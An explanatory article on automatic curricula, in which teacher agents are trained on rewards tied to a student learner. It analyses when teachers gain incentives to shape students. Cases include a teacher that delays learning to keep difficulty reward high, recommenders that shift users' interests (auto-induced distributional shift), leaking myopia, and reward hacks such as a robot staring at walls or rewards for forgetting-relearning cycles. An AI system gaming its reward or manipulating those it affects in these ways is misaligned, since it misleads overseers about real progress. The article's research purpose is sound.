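# Teacher agents rewarded for a student's learning: what they learn to do in automatic curricula and environment design

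## Teacher and student as two linked learners

An automatic curriculum is a way of training a machine-learning system in which one program, the teacher, chooses or builds practice tasks for another program, the student, and adjusts them as the student changes. The teacher may follow a fixed rule, but in many systems it learns too, through training that adjusts its parameters to increase a reward that depends on how the student is doing. Researchers have deliberately built teachers to influence students in this way for mazes, race tracks, walking robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems.

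### A student in a maze

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course describes reinforcement learning as the study of agents that learn by trial and error. One example of such an agent is a small simulated robot in a maze. It sees the squares ahead of it, turns or steps forward, and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if time runs out. The rule that turns what the robot sees into an action is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. One attempt at the maze is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Training changes θ so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

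Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, note that each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended. Although the maze resets, the student's θ carries over from one episode to the next, which is why the choice and order of mazes can matter.

A maze generator has free parameters, such as the positions of the goal and of every wall block, and one complete setting of them gives one particular maze. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) calls such a fully specified environment a level, which is the usual term. A level can also be a race track or a patch of rough ground. A curriculum is the sequence, or the shifting mixture, of levels that the student trains on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the automatic version unsupervised environment design. The developer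 leaves the generator's parameters open, and an algorithm sets them to suit the student's current policy.

### The loop and its two clocks

The arrangement fits in two lines. At step t the teacher supplies a task xₜ, the student trains on it, and the student's parameters change:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, xₜ)

U is the student update, with everything that goes into it: the attempts, their scores, the adjustment of the network. (Strictly, U has some chance in it, since the same student can try the same maze twice and take different paths.) The teacher then receives a reward

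rₜ = R(θₜ, θₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where R need not use all its inputs. A reward for setting mazes that the present student finds hard depends on θₜ and xₜ alone. A reward for progress needs a score from before the update and another from after it.

*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the update U for REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The student moves its parameters θ a small step in the direction that makes its recent actions more likely, with the step multiplied by the return that followed those actions. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed attempt therefore adds nothing to the update.

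Teacher and student learn on different timescales. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), each teacher action trains the student on the chosen task for some number of iterations, and the student's entire training run is a single episode for the teacher. The teacher sees only the resulting score, not the student's parameters θ. Because reinforcement learning usually needs many episodes and this teacher gets one, Matiisen and colleagues used simpler rules that keep a running estimate of the reward from each task.

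In a recent robotics benchmark, the student updates many times for each chance the teacher gets to respond. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, train four-legged robots in simulation on 256 levels at a time, with 32 copies of the robot on each level. For most of the robots, an episode lasts 300 steps and the student's policy changes every 20 steps, so one round of levels contains 8,192 student episodes and 15 rounds of updates. On the smallest training budget, 300 million steps, the teacher can respond to the student only about 120 times.

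A teacher's episode may be as short as the construction of one maze or as long as the student's whole training. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher whose episode is one maze. The teacher changes the layout piece by piece, setting more than 169 parameters. The students try the maze, and the teacher receives a reward, only after the maze is complete. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, so the length of the teacher's episode determines whether a maze's later effects on the student count toward the teacher's return.

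### What a teacher controls, and what it replaces

A teacher has the least control when it chooses tasks from a fixed list. Matiisen and colleagues gave their teacher addition problems sorted by number of digits, and five Minecraft mazes ranging from one room to four rooms with lava and walls between them. A teacher may also set the parameters of a generator, which lets it build levels that nobody listed in advance. Other methods generate levels at random, keep those that score well, and sometimes make small random changes to the levels they keep. Mediratta and colleagues place these methods between the first two. A language model acting as the teacher can write both a problem and its answer. If nothing else checks that answer, the teacher also decides which of the student's replies count as correct, which a teacher that only builds mazes cannot do.

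The older alternative is a fixed syllabus. Matiisen and colleagues tuned one by hand for the Minecraft mazes, with 200,000 steps on the first maze, 400,000 on each of the next three and 600,000 on the last, regardless of what the student had learned. They had to rank the mazes by difficulty and decide how much practice was enough. The automatic teacher did about as well without those decisions, while a student that trained only on the last maze made no progress.

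Domain randomization draws levels at random, usually uniformly over the generator's parameters, instead of following a syllabus. It takes little compute and often works, but it doesn't adapt to the student or account for structure. Dennis and colleagues point out that randomly placed blocks rarely line up into walls, so a student may train for a long time without meeting anything much like a maze. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) treat domain randomization as the limiting case of a teacher, one that assigns the same value to every level.

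Some teachers respond to the student through a fixed rule and do not learn. In the version of the standard terrain curriculum for legged robots that Gilewicz and colleagues test, a group of robots moves to harder ground when at least half of them succeed and back to easier ground when they cover less than half the distance asked of them. A trained teacher's rule changes, because training shifts its parameters toward whatever behaviour has raised its reward, whether or not its designers intended that behaviour.

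Training the teacher does not guarantee a better curriculum either. On the Unitree Go1 robot, students trained on uniformly random terrain solved 34.9% of a set of fairly easy test levels, while students of three trained level generators solved between 24.6% and 29.5%. The promotion rule reached 62.3%, but random sampling from very easy terrain, with no feedback from the student, reached 61.6%. Much of the apparent benefit of teaching on this test therefore came from starting the robot on easy terrain. On types of terrain absent from training, two of the three generators beat uniform sampling, at about 37% against 30%, and the promotion rule led with 45.8%.

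### Why teachers aim for the middle

If the teacher simply sets the hardest tasks available, the student may fail every attempt and learn nothing. The student's solve rate, p, is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. Language models often train with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows that such questions contribute no gradient, the signal that determines which way to move θ.

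If an outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), which many papers call the task's learnability. *PATS* (2026) gives a related but more concrete measure, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one success and at least one failure: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ. The figures for eight attempts are as follows.

| Solve rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
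|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A maze that the student solves one time in ten is still useful, though in more than four groups in ten every attempt will have the same result, and the student will learn nothing from those groups. When the student solves the maze half the time, almost every group contains both successes and failures to compare. Rutherford and colleagues also explain the product p(1 − p) without statistics. In their explanation, p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so a good task needs some of each.

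Tzannetos and colleagues derive this result in a simple setting, where the student has two possible actions, only one of which can reach the goal, and practice on one task does not affect the others. Let p be the student's current solve rate on a task, q the best solve rate any policy could reach on it, and η the size of the student's learning step. The expected movement of the student's parameters toward their target is then 2ηp(1 − p/q), which is largest when p is half of q. If a policy can solve the task every time, q is 1, the expression becomes 2ηp(1 − p), and the peak is at 50%. If the best policy can solve it only 60% of the time, the peak is at 30%.

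The q matters because even a fully trained student may not be able to solve a maze every time. Suppose the maze has a door that opens at random half the time, and no route around it. A student that has learned everything it can solves this maze half the time, so p equals q and the expected improvement is zero. But p(1 − p) is highest when p is one half, so a teacher rewarded for the plain variance gets the maximum reward for a maze that can teach the student nothing more.

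Results for larger systems are weaker, but they point the same way. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves, under some assumptions, that the gain from one training step is at most p(1 − p) times another factor. This rules out large gains from tasks with p near 0 or 1, but does not guarantee large gains at p = 1/2. The paper also finds that dividing by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does, removes p from the bound. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) still finds a peak for GRPO, using a simplified model in which the solve rate on a question changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), and so changes fastest at p = 1/2.

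Training on problems the student solves about half the time works reasonably well in experiments. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) tries several target success rates and gets its best results at 0.5. It presents the variance argument as an intuition that does not prove learning is greatest at that rate. When Foster and colleagues favoured high-variance questions from a standard set of competition mathematics problems, one training method's test accuracy rose from 22.8% to 24.9%. More impressively, the method matched its earlier best in about a third of the steps.

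Two practical difficulties remain. First, the teacher doesn't know p, so it has to estimate it from a handful of attempts or predict it from the question itself. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predictor that cannot tell very easy questions from very hard ones may assign one half to both, and the rewards within every group will still be uniform. Its remedy is to train the selector to predict how much the rewards in a group will vary. Second, a task with a solve rate of zero may be exactly the one the developers care about. Such tasks often need targeted help, according to *AutoScaffold* (2026), such as a partial solution that brings success within the student's reach.

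### From curiosity to language models

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) considered a controller that explores an environment while a second module, the world model, learns to predict what will happen next. An earlier design rewarded the controller wherever the predictions were wrong. In a partly random environment, that reward draws the controller to the random parts and keeps it there, because the prediction errors never stop. Schmidhuber instead rewarded the expected improvement of the predictions. In a small world of 100 states, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Schmidhuber adds that the same principle should suit choosing training examples for any kind of learning system, which is roughly what a teacher does.

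The name "curriculum learning" came later, from a different line of work. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) built on Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on "starting small" and on shaping, which means teaching an animal a trick in stages. Its schedules were fixed. In one experiment, a network that classified images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles did best when it spent the first half of its training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles.

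The two lines of research came together around 2017, when Matiisen and colleagues used a student's progress as the reward for automatically choosing its tasks. A group led by Alex Graves did much the same at about that time, and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had one agent, Alice, set challenges for another, Bob. Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020, in which a trained teacher builds whole levels and is rewarded with the gap between two students' returns. PAIRED was hard to train because the teacher's reward came late and both students kept changing. Mediratta and colleagues recount that the leading methods therefore went back to sorting and altering random levels.

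By 2024 Rutherford and colleagues were selecting levels directly by p(1 − p), where p is the student's solve rate. In 2025 Foster and colleagues applied the same score to language models, using problems with checkable answers, which make the solve rate easy to measure. *Frontier Learning* (2026) starts with 1 if the model ever solves a problem and 0 if it never does, then subtracts the solve rate. Impossible and mastered problems both score zero, and a problem solved just once in many attempts scores highest. In SOAR, also from 2026, the teacher is a language model too, and its reward is the student's measured gain after training on problems the teacher wrote.

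## When a reward gives the teacher a reason to shape the student

SOAR's teacher earns reward when its student improves. A teacher that picks problems by p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, earns the most reward when the student solves about half of them. Both teachers respond to the student, and their curricula may look similar for a while, but only SOAR's teacher is rewarded for changing the student.

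### What happens if the student stops learning

To separate the two, suppose the developer switches off the student update, so that U(θ, x) = θ for every task x. The student still attempts mazes and gets scores, but never learns from them.

If the student is frozen so that it no longer learns, a teacher rewarded for difficulty still ranks mazes as before, however many times the student tries them. This is because the reward depends only on the student's current solve rate. The same ranking persists under regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the student's return there, since neither return depends on the student learning. An improvement reward is m(θₜ₊₁) − m(θₜ), where m(θ) is the student's score on some test. For a frozen student, this is zero on every task, apart from some measurement noise, so it gives the teacher no reason to choose one task over another.

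This frozen-student test is useful because a reward's name can be misleading. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals*, Campbell and Yoon (2023) train a teacher to pick the student's starting positions and reward it with the size of the student's gradients, which they treat as a measure of learning progress. But a developer can compute those gradients without using them to update the student. If the student were frozen this way, the teacher would still prefer the same starting positions, because the reward depends on the size of the gradients and not on whether the student improves. On this test, the reward therefore belongs with difficulty and regret.

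The teachers' students learned faster in a simple maze than students with no teacher. In a task where a simulated hand moves a ball, the better of two versions of the reward also led to higher returns, but neither version helped noticeably in a maze for a simulated ant. The students with the best returns had the smallest gradients early in training, which is a reason to doubt that gradient size tracks learning very closely.

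So far each reward has covered one task and at most one student update. A teacher's training can also add up rewards over many updates, and this changes what the teacher gains from a choice. Added up, improvement rewards collapse to something very simple:

[m(θ₁) − m(θ₀)] + [m(θ₂) − m(θ₁)] + … + [m(θ_T) − m(θ_T₋₁)] = m(θ_T) − m(θ₀)

When the rewards for successive lessons are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the initial one. Suppose one lesson lowers the student's score from 0.2 to 0.1 but prepares it for a second lesson that raises the score to 0.6. A teacher that considers only the immediate reward would avoid the first lesson, which earns −0.1. But the two lessons together earn 0.4, so a teacher trained on the total has good reason to accept the temporary drop.

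Adding up difficulty rewards over many rounds can also give the teacher a reason to delay the student's learning. In an example with two mazes, the student solves maze A half the time, so choosing it earns the teacher 0.25 under p(1 − p), and one round of practice on A teaches the student to solve both mazes every time. The student solves maze B 30% of the time, so choosing it earns 0.21, but practice on B teaches nothing. A teacher that considers only the next reward picks A, and the student learns. Over ten rounds, though, picking A first earns only 0.25 in total, because afterwards neither maze is difficult. Picking B nine times and A last earns 2.14, more than eight times as much.

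Freezing the student can't reveal this danger, because a frozen student never masters anything. Finding out whether a teacher has a reason to plan for the student's future requires looking at how the teacher learns.

### Three premises about credit

The argument that a teacher's training will push it to shape the student's future needs three premises:

1. The teacher's reward depends on the student's parameters.
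2. Those parameters depend on what the teacher chose earlier.
3. The teacher's training rule gives earlier choices credit for later rewards.

Any reward that depends on the student, including difficulty rewards, satisfies the first premise. The second premise holds whenever the student keeps what it learned from one lesson to the next. A developer can prevent this by resetting the student, as SOAR does between the teacher's trials. Most differences between teachers come from the third premise.

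Reinforcement learning usually gives the choice made at step t the credit

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and stops adding at the end of the episode. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Credit for the student's future can therefore run out in two ways: the developer sets γ to zero, or the teacher's episode ends.

A one-step bandit teacher mostly picks the task with the highest running estimate of reward, and it credits each choice only with the immediate reward. If that reward is difficulty, the teacher gains nothing by changing the student. If it is learning progress, the reward is measured across a student update, so the teacher has a reason to change the student, but only in ways that show up immediately. When a lesson leads to improvement three lessons later, the teacher gives that lesson no credit and instead credits the task the student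 is practising when the improvement appears.

When a teacher builds mazes piece by piece and its episode ends with each maze, an early wall gets credit for the reward on the finished maze but none for the reward on the next one. PAIRED trains its teacher this way. The teacher's earlier mazes helped shape its two students' present abilities, but its training treats those abilities as outside the teacher's control.

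All three premises hold when the teacher's episode spans the student's entire training, as in the original set-up of Matiisen and colleagues, and the discount factor is above zero.

The word "episode" can be misleading here, as Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Two concepts of an "episode"*. Developers use it for some natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. But incentives depend on the stretch of time over which an action's consequences can affect the updates that follow it, which Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. The two often coincide, but we have to check the training process to know whether they do. Carlsmith also notes that a system rewarded in training only for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might still acquire the goal of collecting coins forever, since both goals can earn the same reward. So we can use the three premises to work out what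 training directly pushes a teacher towards, but not to rule out that it will learn something else.

### A teacher that lives through a student's whole training

Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, built a teacher for which all three premises hold by design. They describe teaching as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of states, actions, a reward and a rule that determines the next state from only the present state and action. In their version, the state is the student's parameters θ, and the rule is the student's own learning algorithm, U in the earlier notation. The teacher's action changes something the student can't change for itself, such as its starting square in a maze.

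The teacher's basic reward is −1 for every lesson until the student's score on a target task reaches a threshold, at which point the reward becomes 0 and the episode ends. The reward for a single lesson is almost useless because it doesn't depend on which task the teacher chose. Only the sum matters, so a teacher whose student needs 12 lessons does better than one whose student needs 30.

Because such a reward gives little guidance along the way, Lewandowski and colleagues add learning progress, the change in the student's score on the target task after each lesson. They cite a theorem under which an addition of this form leaves the best teaching policy unchanged. That claim is a little too strong here, because the progress terms sum to the final score minus the first, so they preserve the ranking of policies only if the final scores are equal. When students run out of time at different distances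 from the threshold, the extra term also rewards the teacher for how far each one got. The paper's appendix describes the combined reward as a balance between reaching the threshold and raising overall performance.

The teacher also needs information about the student's state. Even a fairly small student network in these experiments had 19,000 parameters, and networks with very different parameters can behave alike, so Lewandowski and colleagues show the teacher the student's behavior instead. They pair a sample of inputs, such as positions the student met in the maze, with the student's outputs, such as the action it currently prefers at each position. A network encodes each pair, and a pooling step merges the results into one short list of numbers that doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. The teacher learns this encoding along with its policy.

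Each teacher episode begins with a new student. The teacher picks a starting square or a range of goals, the student trains on it, and this repeats until the student reaches the threshold or uses up its training budget. In the smallest maze, the teacher chose from 11 starting squares and went through 300 students. Each student had up to 100 lessons of 10 attempts, so training the teacher could take up to 300,000 attempts at the maze. The test is then whether the trained teacher can help a student it hasn't taught before.

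It could. The figures below come from two larger tasks: Four Rooms, a grid divided by walls, and Fetch Reach, where a robot arm moves its gripper to a goal. They give the area under the new student's learning curve, averaged over ten runs. This area is larger when the student learns sooner or reaches a higher score.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's reward | Four Rooms | Fetch Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
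| Student's behaviour | Threshold plus learning progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Student's behaviour | Threshold only | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| Student's raw parameters | Threshold plus learning progress | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| A few hand-picked statistics | Threshold plus learning progress | 24.6 | 31.2 |

The student's raw parameters were nearly useless to the teacher in Four Rooms, although in principle they describe the student completely. The hand-picked statistics came close to the full method, and in Fetch Reach the difference was not statistically significant. Adding learning progress doubled the result for the robot arm.

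In a second set of experiments, the teacher could halve, double or keep the step size of a student learning to classify data. After training on artificial data, the teacher beat the best constant step size on two standard image collections, including with a type of network it had never taught. On a third collection, CIFAR-10, the constant step size did better.

These results show that a teacher can learn from rewards spread over a student's whole training, at least when it has about ten actions and can train with dozens or hundreds of students. They are weaker evidence that the teacher learned to plan. The comparisons vary the teacher's observations and reward, but all of these teachers get credit over the whole episode. A version with the discount set to zero would have shown how much of the benefit came from lessons that only help later. The reward was also the score the developers wanted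 to improve, on the task they cared about, so a teacher that shaped its student's future was doing what they intended.

### When credit reaches further than the design allows

Setting γ to zero or ending the teacher's episode early may not be enough to prevent long-range shaping. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learner made short-sighted in this way stays short-sighted. Their main example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner itself. A teacher whose past lessons determine which student it faces today is in much the same position.

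Krueger and colleagues define an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance. They call it revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. If the first two premises hold, a teacher has the incentive, and whether training reveals it depends on the third.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Its rewards are as follows.

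| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever happened in the previous round, defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like teaching a lesson that lowers the teacher's reward now and raises it later. The agent trains with γ = 0, which counts only immediate reward, so the designers expect it to defect. If it cooperates, training has credited its actions with reward from later rounds.

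Plain REINFORCE passed the test and learned to defect. Carlsmith, discussing this result, was unsure why an agent in an unexpectedly good round wouldn't reinforce whatever had led to it. It doesn't because each reward has two separate parts, one from the last move and one from the present move. Once the policy is fixed, the present move is a random draw independent of the last one, so the bonus from the last move is no more likely to accompany cooperation than the policy's probabilities imply. Averaged over many draws, that bonus contributes nothing to the update.

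The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the worst 20% become copies of agents from the best 20%, with small random changes to settings such as the step size. The individual agents were as short-sighted as before, but in large populations with short intervals they often cooperated. A test with ordinary prediction instead of reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict on the next round, and agents in large populations learned to make the bad guess.

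Part of the explanation is that selection can work over a longer period than the learning inside each agent. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues used a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop and rewarded it with the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every round, so it must also work in another way. The suggested mechanism is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have the higher reward when selection happens.

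The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action, and with γ = 0 that estimate is the average reward the action has brought so far. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, because it had repeated cooperation often enough that its average for cooperating came mainly from rounds that followed cooperation. The agents started with one artificial memory of a bad defection and with cooperation as their previous move. Without such a start, they always learned to defect.

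That result is directly relevant to bandit teachers, which also keep a running average for each task. If a teacher sets the same kind of task many times in a row, its average for that task includes the effects of its own earlier lessons. The teacher can therefore learn to favor tasks that pay off later, even though its rule has no term for future reward. This effect is probably weak in most curricula, given how carefully the Q-learning agents had to be set up, but a one-step rule does not guarantee that the teacher ignores future reward.

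The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop. However, groups of ten agents with selection after every round still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

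Swapping failed as a remedy in a simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues built the site so that showing an article makes users like its topic more, and users who see things they like visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Swapping recommenders between copies of the site did not noticeably reduce it. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hindered learning, because the copies had become so different that what worked in one no longer suited another.

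For teachers, the equivalent would be to train several teacher–student pairs and rotate the teachers. A teacher that spent a lesson on groundwork would then raise another teacher's reward instead of its own. But students given different lessons grow less alike, as the news sites did, so the failed case is probably the better guide.

Outer loops are common because developers routinely try several versions of a system and keep the best. If a developer keeps the teacher whose students finish with the highest scores, that choice favors long-range shaping, even if every candidate teacher learned one step at a time. Carlsmith thinks selection by researchers is generally weak compared with gradient descent. The population experiments suggest why, since they needed frequent selection among many agents, while a developer comparing finished students may get only one selection per training run.

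Credit might also leak between teacher and student when one language model plays both roles. Sharing parameters is not enough. An update that rewards the model for solving a problem may also change how it writes problems, but without crediting any particular problem for what came later. The roles are more closely linked if they share a single return, or if gradients can pass from one to the other. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes how gradients pass between positions in ordinary language-model training. The model predicts only the next token (roughly, the next word) at each position, but it computes later predictions partly from its internal results at earlier positions. Gradients flow back along those connections, so training makes the earlier results useful for later tokens as well. A teacher and student trained on one continuous text could affect each other in the same way, though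 this is an argument from analogy.

A capable teacher might look ahead even without any leak. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that wants only its present reward may still not press the button, if it reasons that its predecessor thinks the same way and that its own choice is therefore evidence of what the predecessor did. Training would tend to correct such an agent, because pressing the button always earns more in the current episode. A 2026 essay, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, makes this point about models that seek reward for every copy sharing their weights. Training pushes against helping other episodes when doing so lowers reward in the present one, but the pressure may be weak or absent when it doesn't. A teacher that builds one maze at a time would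 therefore lose reward if it built a lower-scoring maze for the sake of the student's future. If two mazes scored the same, training would not favor either one for its later effect on the student.

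## Learning progress as the teacher's reward

A teacher rewarded for learning progress earns reward when the student's score changes. For a single task i, the progress at step t is

LPᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t′)

where xᵢ is the student's score on the task and t′ is some earlier moment. This reward solves the problem of the maze with the random door, because the score stops moving once the student has learned all it can there. Minecraft has natural cases of the same problem. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, point out that a player can collect jungle planks only in a jungle. A student that starts in one 20% of the time can't get past a 20% solve rate, however well it plays.

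The formula leaves open which tasks to score, how far back t′ should lie, and what to do when a score falls. These choices determine what the teacher is rewarded for. In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan consider a robot rewarded for recent drops in its own prediction errors. Such a robot can earn reward without learning anything by bumping into walls, where the outcome is hard to predict, and then stopping to stare at one, where nothing happens and its error falls. They fixed this by comparing the robot's error in each situation with its error in the last similar one. With that change, a simulated robot started with the easiest way of playing with a toy, moved on to a harder one, and spent little time on the sounds that made the toy move at random.

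### Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

Matiisen and colleagues also compare like with like. The basic version of their bandit teacher repeats four steps:

1. The teacher chooses a task, and the student trains on it for a while.
2. The teacher takes the student's new score and subtracts the score from the last visit to the same task. The difference is the reward r.
3. It updates a running estimate for that task, Q ← 0.1r + 0.9Q.
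4. It then usually picks the task with the largest |Q|, and one time in ten it picks at random.

Q is a rough estimate of the slope of the student's learning curve on the task. The difference between two scores is noisy, so Matiisen and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the slope. The Naive variant trains on a task several times in a row and fits a straight line through the scores. The Window variant fits the line through the last ten scores on a task, whenever they occurred. The Sampling variant keeps the recent rewards for each task, draws one at random for each, and picks the task whose draw has the largest absolute value.

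Taking the absolute value lets the teacher return to tasks the student is forgetting. Practice is useful both when the student's curve rises steeply, because it is learning the task, and when the curve falls steeply, because it is forgetting it. A flat curve means that the student has either mastered the task or can't yet do it. The teacher takes the absolute value only when choosing a task, and the reward itself keeps its sign.

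The basic version does this imperfectly. Suppose the student's score on a neglected task has dropped by 0.4 when the teacher next tries it. Q goes from 0 to −0.04, which makes the teacher more likely to return to the task. But if the student then regains 0.1 on each visit, the positive rewards cancel the negative one, and after three visits Q is almost zero even though the student has regained only 0.3 of the 0.4 it lost. The Sampling variant avoids this because it never averages gains and losses together.

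In the first experiment, a recurrent neural network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. The teacher set the mixture of number lengths in each batch of 40,960 problems, and Matiisen and colleagues counted the steps the network took to reach 99% accuracy, averaged over three runs. Taking the absolute value improved nearly every variant, and the variants that used it beat the best hand-made schedule from earlier work. They mostly lost this advantage when the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, and sampling all the tasks equally did surprisingly well.

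For the five Minecraft mazes, Matiisen and colleagues used only the Window variant, with a window of 10,000 time steps. It matched the hand-tuned schedule and learned about ten times faster than uniform sampling, again over three runs. In the first maze, a single room, the student could get almost the full reward by driving backwards in circles. A penalty for moving backwards fixed this in most runs, but they discarded some of the runs that still failed, which makes the results look more reliable than they were.

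A teacher that sets continuous parameters, such as the height and spacing of obstacles on a track, can't rely on a list of tasks because it may never visit exactly the same task twice. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) measures progress as the absolute difference between each new score and the score on the most similar earlier task. Its teacher, ALP-GMM, groups its last 250 tasks into clusters and samples mostly from those with high average progress, but picks one task in five at random.

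A simulated two-legged walker taught this way mastered 39.6% of the test tracks, against 18.2% with random tracks. Covar-GMM, a similar teacher that counts only gains, reached 33.3%. On harder tracks with 12 parameters, a four-legged walker reached 80% with ALP-GMM and 68% with a hand-made curriculum based on knowing which tracks were easy. The hand-made curriculum ended on the hardest tracks, and the student forgot the simpler ones. It still did better than ALP-GMM for a walker with short legs, because most tracks were impossible for that walker and knowing where to start mattered more. Covar-GMM did better than ALP-GMM in an artificial test where scores could never fall, which fits the idea that counting losses helps because students forget.

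When scores are noisy, taking absolute values can make noise look like progress. Suppose each score is a single success or failure and the student has stopped learning. Two attempts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average "progress" is twice the variance from earlier, and the maze with the random door becomes attractive again. Portelas and colleagues compare single episodes, though their scores are finer than success or failure. Matiisen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by averaging first and taking the absolute value afterwards. So do Kanitscheider and colleagues, who subtract a slow moving average of the solve rate from a fast one. They show that the difference is mostly noise when the two measurements are close together in time, and that it misses recent changes when they are far apart.

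### Reward for going in circles

Suppose a student has two tasks, A and B, and practising either one raises its score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2. The student starts at 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, and the teacher alternates between them, beginning with A. The scores swap after the first step and swap back after the second, and their sum stays at 1.0 throughout.

| What the teacher earns reward for | Total after 10 steps | Total after 20 steps |
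|---|---|---|
| Gain on the practised task, measured before and after | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Signed change, summed over both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute change, summed over both tasks | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Change since the last visit to the same task | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row shows the basic rule of Matiisen and colleagues. If the teacher knows the starting scores, its first visit to A earns 0.2. Every later visit earns nothing, because the student always scores 0.6 just after practising a task, the same as on the previous visit. The 0.2 is still slightly wrong, since the student has lost its gain on A by the tenth step, but the teacher can't earn it again. A teacher that treats unknown starting scores as zero would instead earn 0.6 on the first visit to each task and nothing afterwards.

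The Naive variant measures the slope only within one block of practice, during which the score climbs from 0.4 to 0.6. The score falls between blocks, when the teacher isn't measuring, so the teacher gets a positive reward each time it returns to the task.

If the reward is the signed change in a single fixed measure, a cycle that returns the student to its old parameters earns exactly zero, because the gains and losses cancel, as they did in the earlier sum of improvement rewards. They need not cancel when the reward is the gain on the practised task, because the measure then changes at each step, from A's score to B's. Taking absolute values also prevents cancellation.

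Real students do forget and relearn in this way. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) trained a student on a small grid with walls until it solved 80% of its attempts. They then moved it to an empty grid until its solve rate on the first task was 10% or lower, and repeated the cycle. In all ten runs, the student forgot and relearned the first task every time. The forgetting slowed with repetition in six runs, but the cycle stayed fairly regular in the other four. A teacher rewarded for gains on the practised task would have received about 0.7 for each relearning.

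People set the schedule in that experiment, but Kanitscheider and colleagues saw an automatic curriculum fall into a cycle by itself. Their student had to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on request, and the curriculum gave 90% of the practice to roughly the fifth of the tasks with the most progress. One version counted only gains as progress. When the student got better at collecting saplings, this version set more tasks on the surface, which made the student better at fetching other surface items too. Meanwhile its underground skills decayed, but falling scores did not count. Only 24 of the items were on the surface, so the number of items the student could fetch dropped sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps the curriculum detected some progress underground and the student quickly recovered, but later the cycle repeated.

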